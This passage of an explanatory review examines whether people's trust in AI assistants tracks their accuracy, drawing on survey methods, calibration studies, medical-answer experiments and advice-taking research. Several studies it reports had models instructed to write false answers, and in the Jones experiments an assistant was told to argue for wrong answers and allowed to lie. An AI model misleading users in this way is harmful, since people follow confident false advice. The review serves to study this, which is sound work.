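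King and colleagues convert such comparisons into a number. With three vignettes, a person gets 1 if she rates her own case below the lowest vignette, 2 if she rates it equal to the lowest, 3 if she rates it between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7. The woman in P gets 4 and the woman in Q gets 5, so Q now ranks higher.

If the steps on each person's scale are about equal, researchers can go further and convert her answer into a percentage:

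trust = 50 + 40 × (own rating − rating of the 50% assistant) / (rating of the 90% assistant − rating of the 50% assistant)

This gives 50 + 40 × (6 − 5) / (7 − 5) = 70% for the woman in P and 50 + 40 × (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 80% for the woman in Q. If both assistants are right 80% of the time, the trust–accuracy gap is −10 points in P and zero in Q. The scores of 6 and 4 alone would not have been enough to calculate these gaps.

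The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the described cases as for their own. A user who is fond of her assistant, for example, might judge it more kindly than the ones described. The second, vignette equivalence, is that people understand each vignette in the same way. "Everyday questions" might suggest recipes in one country and school exams in another, so the description should include some examples. Willingness to trust also depends on more than accuracy, so someone who rates her assistant lower because it stores her questions will seem to doubt its answers.

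King and colleagues recommend asking about the person's own case first, then presenting the vignettes in random order. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, found that direct comparisons, such as asking people which described assistant is most like theirs, gave inconsistent and less informative answers. To save money, researchers can give the vignettes to only some of the respondents, or to a separate random sample of the same population, and use a statistical model to estimate the correction for everyone else. Even a survey without vignettes, such as the Melbourne one, could therefore be corrected, as long as the new sample came from the same population and used the scale in the same way.

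### Fear and politics

Norris found that people under many repressive governments say they trust their government a lot, and some may be afraid to say anything else. In the Life in Transition Survey, trust in the government was highest in Uzbekistan, followed by Tajikistan and Sweden. The three figures are similar but probably don't mean the same thing.

Answering a question about a chatbot is less dangerous than answering one about the president, but some questions about AI are close to questions about the government, such as whether current laws make AI safe to use. On a seven-point scale, the average answer to that question was 5.2 in China and 5.1 in both Egypt and Saudi Arabia, compared with 3.7 in Germany and 3.3 in Finland. Fear could have raised the first three averages, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are high, because the average was also 5.2 in Nigeria and 5.3 in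 India, where elections are competitive and people criticise their governments loudly. A list experiment could settle whether fear affects the answers about trust, by giving all respondents a list of things people might trust and adding "answers from AI chatbots" to the list for half of them.

Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of these difficulties, because national habits, standards and fears change slowly. Seventeen of the countries also took part in a 2022 survey. By 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. A Japanese tendency to choose the middle of the scale could explain why Japan ranks so low, but it can hardly explain the drop. However, respondents may have understood "AI" differently in 2024, because ChatGPT came out just after the 2022 survey.

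### Who answered the survey

The Melbourne samples did not always match the education levels of a country's adults. University graduates made up 87% of respondents in India and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 31% in Germany. Across the whole survey, 52% of people with a university education were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of those without one. Differences in education could therefore explain some of the gap in trust between countries.

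Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge in their appendices that their samples from emerging economies contain too many graduates. They say this is common in online surveys, whose respondents in such countries also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the general population. When they repeated the comparisons controlling for age and education, the pattern stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows how much education could matter. If graduates make up a share s of the sample and a share p of the adult population, and are d points more likely to trust AI than other people are, the published figure is too high by

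(s − p) × d

The survey has no figures for the whole population, so this estimate assumes that 15% of adults in India and Nigeria are graduates. Using the survey's 13-point difference, the Indian figure would be too high by (0.87 − 0.15) × 13 ≈ 9 points. The table also includes a more extreme assumption about d.

| Country | Published figure | Adjusted, if d = 13 | Adjusted, if d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
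| Nigeria | 79% | 71% | 54% |
| India | 76% | 67% | 47% |
| Germany (no adjustment) | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Education might account for about nine points of the 44-point gap between India and Germany. It is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because that would require a 61-point difference within India, with about 84% of graduates willing to trust AI and 23% of other Indians.

But reweighting can't fix everything. Of about 1,000 respondents in India, only 130 or so had no degree, and the calculation uses them to represent 85% of the country's adults. Chance alone could move this group's result by eight points either way. They are also unusual in having joined an online survey panel, and people who seldom go online may have quite different views of AI. Controlling for education, as Gillespie and colleagues did, has the same weakness. Income could matter even more than education, since 69%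 of people who described themselves as high-income were willing to trust AI, compared with 32% of those who described themselves as low-income. But richer people are often graduates, so researchers can't simply add the two corrections together.

The difference between India and Germany is probably real, although it may be much smaller than 44 points. Smaller differences are much less certain. Sampling error alone could have reversed the order of Finland (25%) and Japan (28%).

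### Countries are not people

Country averages can also easily mislead readers about individuals. People with high incomes are about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes, even though people in poorer countries tend to trust it more than people in richer ones. Concluding from the country averages that poorer people trust AI more would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from the averages of groups.

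Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that in a poor country, 60% of low earners and 80% of high earners trust AI, and that in a rich country the figures are 30% and 50%. High earners trust AI more in each country, but the poor country as a whole trusts it more. (Respondents in the Melbourne survey chose their own income group, so a high earner in Nigeria may earn less than a low earner in Finland.)

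The same caution applies to reliability. Even if trust were highest in countries where assistants make the most mistakes, that would not show that people are drawn to bad advice, because within every country, people who get better answers might still trust their assistants more.

### The same assistant in different languages

Equal trust isn't equally justified if an assistant is more accurate in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. GPT-4o, the best of the three, got 81% right in English, 78% in German, 77% in Japanese and 76% in French and Mandarin. If users in every language had estimated its accuracy at 80%, their estimate would have been one point too low in English and four points too high in Mandarin.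 The differences were much larger for a weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B, which got 67% right in English and 34% in German.

Newer models may have narrowed these gaps. The gaps may also have been smaller than they looked, because Rathi and colleagues used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin questions. Bad translation can make a model seem worse than it is, and in a survey it can make a country seem less trusting.

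They also studied how people respond to an assistant's tone. They prompted the models to add phrases such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" to their answers, and counted how often answers with strong phrases were wrong. Then they recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, with the opening words of an AI's reply but not the answer itself. For each question, people chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer. Multiplying the error rate of confident answers by the rate at which people relied on confident replies gives a rough risk that someone will follow a confident mistake.

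| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded replies people relied on | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure, even though GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese. In line with Japanese custom, it used weak phrases such as "I think" in 59% of its answers. Readers seem to allow for this custom, since the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. A phrase that readers take as a warning in one language may therefore seem merely polite in another.

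The risk figures are estimates. They multiply error rates from exam-style questions by reliance rates from geography trivia, which assumes that people would follow right and wrong answers equally often. The participants were also unusual in being fluent in two languages, and those who read in Japanese may not resemble the Japanese public. Still, the Japanese readers relied most on a confident AI, while Japan had nearly the lowest trust of all 47 countries in the Melbourne survey. This contrast is a good reason not to treat a country's stated trust as a measure of how its people will act on an answer.

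To compare countries fairly, researchers would have to measure both trust and accuracy in each language. They could collect real questions from people in each country, have local experts mark an assistant's replies, and ask that assistant's users how likely the replies are to be right. The gaps between trust and accuracy would be easier to compare than the levels of trust, because each gap would account for how good the answers are in that language.

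## Can people tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones?

Knowing an assistant's overall accuracy is of limited help to someone deciding whether to act on a particular reply. Researchers have tested how well people judge single replies by showing them answers the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. In the largest of these experiments, people did only slightly better than guessing. Participants in some medical studies did much better, partly because of where the wrong answers came from.

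### Estimates for three older models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 40 questions to each of 301 native English speakers living in the United States. For each question, participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, on subjects ranging from high-school physics to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions.

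The first 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. In the table, a calibration error (ECE) of 0 is perfect, and a discrimination score (AUC) of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE of people's estimates | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of the model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
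| AUC of people's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of the model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

People overestimated the models, and two published figures show roughly by how much. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in the ECE, so the trust–accuracy gap can't be larger than the ECE. Steyvers and colleagues' "overconfidence error" counts only the levels of confidence at which people trusted too much. For GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.264 and the overconfidence error was 0.220, so at most 0.044 of the ECE came from too little trust. Average trust was therefore between 18 and 26 points above accuracy. The same reasoning gives 17 to 29 points for PaLM 2 and 0 to 17 points for GPT-4o mini.

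The AUC figures mean that people gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 60% of the time. Participants who thought they knew a topic well did not do measurably better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

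All three models are now old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2022), and current assistants make fewer mistakes and explain themselves differently. The 18 to 26 point figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the public overestimates assistants today. People may still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since a reader who doesn't know the subject has little to go on except how the answer is written.

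### The "calibration gap"

Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence in a model's answer and the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to that answer. Users don't normally see this probability. The calibration gap is therefore different from the gap between trust and accuracy. In one of their illustrations, the model's confidence in an answer is 46% while a reader's is 95%.

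Suppose a model gives each of its answers a 90% chance of being right, readers do the same, and 60% of the answers are right. The readers match the model's confidence, but their trust is 30 points too high. A reader who says 60% would differ from the model by 30 points and have no gap between trust and accuracy.

The comparison can still show whether the model's wording leaves out information that readers could use. In this experiment, the models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations could hardly tell them apart.

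### Longer and chattier answers

Steyvers and colleagues gave another 179 people answers with long, short or no explanations. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation were about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But longer explanations did not help them spot mistakes, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

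Longer answers therefore raised trust in both right and wrong answers. With models that were right about half the time, this made users overestimate accuracy even more. If users trusted a very accurate assistant too little, padding its answers would bring their trust closer to its actual accuracy, but it wouldn't help them notice its mistakes.

Conversational style can also raise trust. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

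Everyone in that experiment received a false answer, so it can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true from false. The style may raise belief in true answers by the same amount, as length did. Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to press before going on. Nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, which suggests a warning alone does little to reduce trust. But those who pressed the optional button may have been more suspicious to begin with.

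### Confidence the user can see

If a model's own confidence is a better guide than its prose, the obvious remedy is to put that confidence into words. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the models were. They then kept only the ratings of explanations whose opening phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher.

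| | ECE, usual wording | ECE, matched wording | AUC, usual wording | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65, still better than with the usual wording. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

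Even if an assistant's wording reflected the model's confidence perfectly, it would separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as that confidence does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one good method of measuring confidence, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It also simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting that error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of the model's right answers.

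An AI's stated confidence can do harm when it is high for wrong answers or low for right ones. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reports an experiment in which 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a supposed AI with high, moderate or low confidence, and then answered again. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. The stated confidence suited the advice on eight puzzles (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was moderate on the other five.

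| | Confidence suited the advice | Confidence was the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of correct answers | +20 points | +2 points |
| Index of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

An index above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. The effect was largest when the AI gave right advice with low confidence. Most people who had started with a wrong answer ignored that advice. Participants also found the AI's help much more useful when the AI was highly confident than when it was slightly confident, but only a little more useful when its confidence matched whether the advice was right than when it didn't.

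Fregosi and colleagues call the two conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but a real assistant could be calibrated in this way only if it could identify which of its answers were wrong. The experiment therefore compares an ideal signal with a misleading one, and has no condition without a signal. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so part of the difference could come from the puzzles.

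### First impressions of labels and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested designs closer to those in commercial products, on a much larger scale. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble about confidence, source icons, source icons plus a sentence of assurance or doubt, or nothing.

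On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, that difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. The errors weren't especially subtle. One answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The confidence shown, which had no connection to whether an answer was right, therefore changed people's ratings about as much as correctness did, though neither changed them much. The type of indicator mattered even less, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

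Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. Trust rose after right answers and fell steeply after wrong ones, and the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. A single known success or failure can therefore outweigh the impression a label has made. The indicators could still be useful when people don't know whether an answer is right.

People may struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones partly because they disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users before their experiment. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or how faithful the answer was to a source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, which would give that user less reason to check it. The researchers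 also surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2025, and 79% were at least moderately confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The experiment's results suggest that many of them were too confident.

Sources can be more useful when people can read them. Nobody could open a link in a screenshot, so the icons were only decorative. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Broken links or poor sources would presumably not help, according to the paper.

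More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. When Villavicencio and colleagues coloured each word by how uncertain the model was about it, participants agreed with the model in 73% of cases, compared with 67% when they saw no uncertainty information.

### Medical answers

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate than non-medical ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the topic was medical.

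Other researchers have found anything from poor to quite good judgement of medical answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer patients' questions from a website where doctors reply. Four physicians sorted the replies into high and low accuracy. The researchers then showed 96 lay people a random selection, mixed with replies written by doctors, and asked whether each was valid. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 replies about problems such as chest pain, a rash and a child's fever. The table shows how often people accepted accurate and inaccurate replies in these studies and in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, when participants saw no information about uncertainty.

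| Where the wrong answers came from | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own weak replies | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini's own mistakes, with web search allowed | 82% | 47% |
| An AI told to write inaccurate replies | 75% | 23% |

The first row is from Shekar and colleagues, the second is from Villavicencio and colleagues, and the last is an average across the replies in Denecke and Gabarron's study. Participants in the last study were much better at telling right from wrong, but an AI told to be inaccurate probably makes cruder mistakes than one meant to be accurate. Whatever leads a model to make an unintended mistake may also make that mistake plausible to readers. The "low accuracy" group in the first row also included replies that physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so accepting a reply from that group wasn't always an error.

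Denecke and Gabarron's averages combine very different results. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate reply about heartburn, but 27% accepted the one about chest pain and 36% the one about a headache with disturbed vision. Bad advice about either of the last two could be far more dangerous. Denecke and Gabarron classified the replies themselves, without having a clinician check them.

Tone made little difference in Denecke and Gabarron's study, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. This seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who found that "I am not sure" lowered trust a good deal. But the answers in that study opened with a blunt statement of doubt, and a milder phrase in the middle of medical advice is easier to miss. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy, so they may have missed a real effect.

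### Questions that somebody else chose

In all these studies, the researchers supplied the questions. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient, and they acknowledge that this leaves out a patient's knowledge of her condition and her emotional investment in the reply. A woman who already takes the blood-pressure drug in Warren and colleagues' experiment would probably notice a starting dose five times too high. But if she hoped to avoid a trip to hospital, she might be quicker to believe a reassuring answer. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well real users tell right answers from wrong ones.

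Most participants also had nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat $5 or $8 for 40 judgements, which gave people little reason to study each explanation. They also told those judging trivia not to look anything up. Participants therefore made their estimates without the risk that Jacovi and Miller consider necessary for trust. They also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is one way a user might expose a mistake.

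### When wrong answers become rarer

The experiments contain a great many wrong answers. The share was between 37% and 50% for Steyvers and colleagues, half for Fregosi and colleagues and for Villavicencio and colleagues, a third for Denecke and Gabarron, and 100% for Liao and Sundar. Researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study how people respond to them, but users of current assistants probably meet far fewer on everyday questions. This changes the trust–accuracy gap even if people judge each answer exactly as before. If r is a person's average trust in right answers, w her average trust in wrong ones and a the assistant's accuracy, then

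gap = ra + w(1 − a) − a

Suppose a user rates every answer either 90% or 60%. She gives the higher rating to 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so r is 0.78 and w is 0.72. Her AUC is 0.60, about the same as participants had in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

| Assistant's accuracy | Her average trust | Trust–accuracy gap | Share right among answers she rates 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
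| 50% | 75% | +25 points | 60% |
| 63% | 76% | +13 points | 72% |
| 85% | 77% | −8 points | 89% |
| 95% | 78% | −17 points | 97% |

The user overtrusts the weakest assistant and undertrusts the strongest, although she is equally bad at spotting both assistants' mistakes. If she acts only on answers she rates 90% likely to be right, she follows 40% of each assistant's wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, she follows 20 wrong ones from the weakest assistant and two from the strongest.

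UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, citing results that Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. That conclusion depends on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o mini got only 63% right, compared with 85% on the full set of 5,000 trivia questions they chose from. Participants' average trust in its answers was somewhere between 63% and 80%. If they had judged an ordinary sample of those questions in the same way, they might well have trusted the model too little.

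People would probably also judge answers differently if the assistant made fewer mistakes. They may come to expect right answers and read less carefully. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer, and they missed more than half in one condition where only 10% of the items were targets. A better assistant's mistakes may also be harder to spot. An experiment with a realistic error rate would reveal such effects, but it would need many more answers per person. If 5% of answers are wrong, a set of 40 contains only two mistakes, too few to tell whether a particular user can recognise them.

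## Do people adjust their trust after seeing an assistant succeed and fail?

Someone who can't spot individual mistakes could still learn, over many answers, that one assistant is right more often than another. Her trust would then track reliability. To test for this, researchers vary an adviser's accuracy and measure how people's trust changes, which also shows whether reliability causes the trust.

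### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known early experiments used statistical models rather than chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people predicted how well business students had done or, in two of the five studies, how much air traffic US states had. Some participants first saw a model's predictions next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's, usually their own. Participants who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than those who had not, although it was more accurate than they were. This was generally true even of those who had seen that its predictions were better than their own.

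People estimated the model's accuracy better after seeing it make errors, even though the result above looks like a failure to respond to reliability. In the first study, a prediction earned a dollar if it came within 5 percentiles of a student's true standing. People who hadn't watched the model expected 47% of its predictions to come that close, while those who had watched only the model expected 28%. The bonuses it would have earned imply a true figure of about 18%. Seeing its errors therefore cut the gap between expected and actual accuracy from about 29 points to about 10.

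People misjudged how the model compared with themselves. Seeing the model make errors lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in that person's predictions in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what seems to be the opposite. They gave participants identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph, the average weight of advice was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from people. The pattern was the same when they predicted the ranking of pop songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive.

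Both findings can be true because the participants in the second set of experiments had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Those in the first set also preferred the algorithm, or were indifferent, until they saw it err. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies that attributes the conflict to differences between tasks. People tend to prefer AI for tasks where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

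Neither set of experiments directly tested whether trust tracks reliability. Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had and hadn't seen a model perform, but didn't vary how good the model was. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* comes closer. In its experiments, people's aversion to algorithms disappeared as the errors they learned about became smaller.

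### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones and colleagues varied the accuracy of a conversational assistant. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those questions again.

The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation,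 and others never did.

| Experiment | Question in the last conversation | Correct answers shown? | Followed helpful | Followed mixed | Followed unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, half of whom had conversations) | One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
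| 3 | The same | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (adults recruited online) | One the person was sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied more on assistants that had been more accurate. Fitting the line T = α + βR to these figures, with reliance in place of trust, gives a slope β with feedback of 0.34 in the first experiment, 0.46 in the third and 0.70 in the fourth. Without feedback, the slope is 0.01 in the second experiment and −0.10 in the third. The slopes aren't strictly comparable, because the last question differed between experiments and the fourth had no assistant that was always wrong.

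The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so the negative slope doesn't show that people preferred the worse assistant. Only 97 people were in that comparison, so the true difference could be about 20 points away from the measured one, and the comparison could have missed a modest tendency to favor the better assistant. The effect of feedback is much more certain, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third experiment and it changed the gap between the two assistants by 56 points.

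In the last conversation of the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so the 67% of people with a helpful assistant who changed their answer were misled. They gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of. They had some reason to, because the assistant had been right all four times before. Their trust had followed its record, and the researchers then changed its behaviour without telling them.

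### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on assistants from the start and relied on them less after seeing evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on an assistant only after it had proved reliable. In the first experiment, when the mixed assistant disagreed with people, they followed it 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. For the unhelpful assistant, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

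A good record had less effect. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with an AI adviser switched to its side 83% of the time in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four conversations with a helpful AI, they did so 90% of the time, but the rise could be due to chance. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of a good record, because advisers argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations and only about half of the last ones. The rise is larger, from 74% to 90%, when the last conversations are compared with first conversations in which the AI was also right only about half the time. The evidence for this larger rise is weaker because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. Reliance also had little room to grow, since it started at around 80%.

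People without feedback resisted some false claims but did not conclude that the assistant making them was unreliable. In the early conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant came to agree with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the last conversation, the group relied on the two assistants about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to hold the disagreement against the assistant.

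This resistance depended on how confident people were. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth gave AI advisers an advantage of about 17 points with people who were 90% confident, but only about one point with people who were 50% confident. So people who know little about a subject, and most need to notice an error, are the least likely to notice it.

### Human advisers and one-line hints

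The fourth experiment also used human advisers, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In the last conversation, participants relied on the AI 90% of the time if it had a helpful record and 55% if it did not. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

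This difference is more likely to come from the advisers' arguments than from a general preference for machines over people. Jones and colleagues called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and 53% of the participants who had talked to a person thought it was an AI. But the AI's messages were about four times as long, and human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations even when they were arguing for the right answer, compared with 5% for the AI. Someone who learns that her adviser was right but remembers a silly explanation has little reason to trust later advice.

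In the third experiment, half the participants received only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, they followed a helpful source of hints 25% of the time and an unhelpful one 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive, but there was no clear sign that people needed it to learn from the assistant's record. They may have treated the assistant as an instrument and learned whether it was accurate.

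### What people said about the assistant

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from the first two experiments.

| Rating | Feedback? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it said incorrect things | Yes | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it said incorrect things | No | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| How likely they would be to follow its advice in real life | Yes | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
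| How likely they would be to follow its advice in real life | No | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Even without feedback, people noticed that the helpful assistant made fewer errors, but they rated an assistant that was always wrong the same as one that was wrong half the time. Their behaviour did not reflect the difference they noticed, so their stated trust tracked reliability slightly better than their behavioural trust did.

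Stated trust and behavior also differed among participants who received feedback. They rated the unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for real-life advice, yet 61% had just followed its advice in the last conversation. They were unsure about the question, so following an adviser they doubted but who made a good argument may have seemed better than guessing. They also gave their ratings after seeing whether that last piece of advice was right.

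### Limits of the experiments

The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth, which used other adults, had no group without feedback. Participants did not earn more for being right. Five conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of use.

The assistants in these experiments were also unusual. Ordinary assistants aren't told to defend wrong answers, and they are very unlikely to be wrong every time. They may also back down from a mistake as soon as the user objects, which the assistants here did in only 4% of conversations. People might therefore learn more from how ordinary assistants behave than they did in these experiments.

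The choice of questions removed another clue. Earlier studies of human advisers found that people could sometimes judge an adviser without feedback, partly by noticing how often the adviser agreed with them. Suppose a person is right on a share q of two-choice questions, the adviser is right on a share R, and their errors are independent. They will then agree on this share of questions:

agreement = qR + (1 − q)(1 − R)

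If a person is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), they agree with a perfect adviser 80% of the time and with one that is always wrong only 20% of the time, so agreement is a good guide to accuracy. If q is 0.5, they agree half the time whatever the adviser's accuracy. To control for what people could learn from agreement, Jones and colleagues chose the early questions so that each person had been wrong about half of them and the assistant disagreed on half. Their results therefore show that people didn't track accuracy when neither feedback nor agreement could help them. People have a better chance of tracking it when they ask an assistant about their own field, though they mostly ask about things they don't know.

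### Learning what "90% sure" means

Li and Steyvers gave participants much better conditions for learning in their experiment with coloured dots. Participants judged 50 of the simulated AI's answers, found out immediately after each one whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The experiment tested whether people could learn how well the AI's stated confidence predicted whether it was right. It didn't test whether people trust a more accurate AI more, because the AI was right half the time in every group.

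Each person saw an AI with one of four kinds of confidence. The overconfident AI gave confidence numbers that were too high, the underconfident AI gave numbers that were too low, and the reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
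| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

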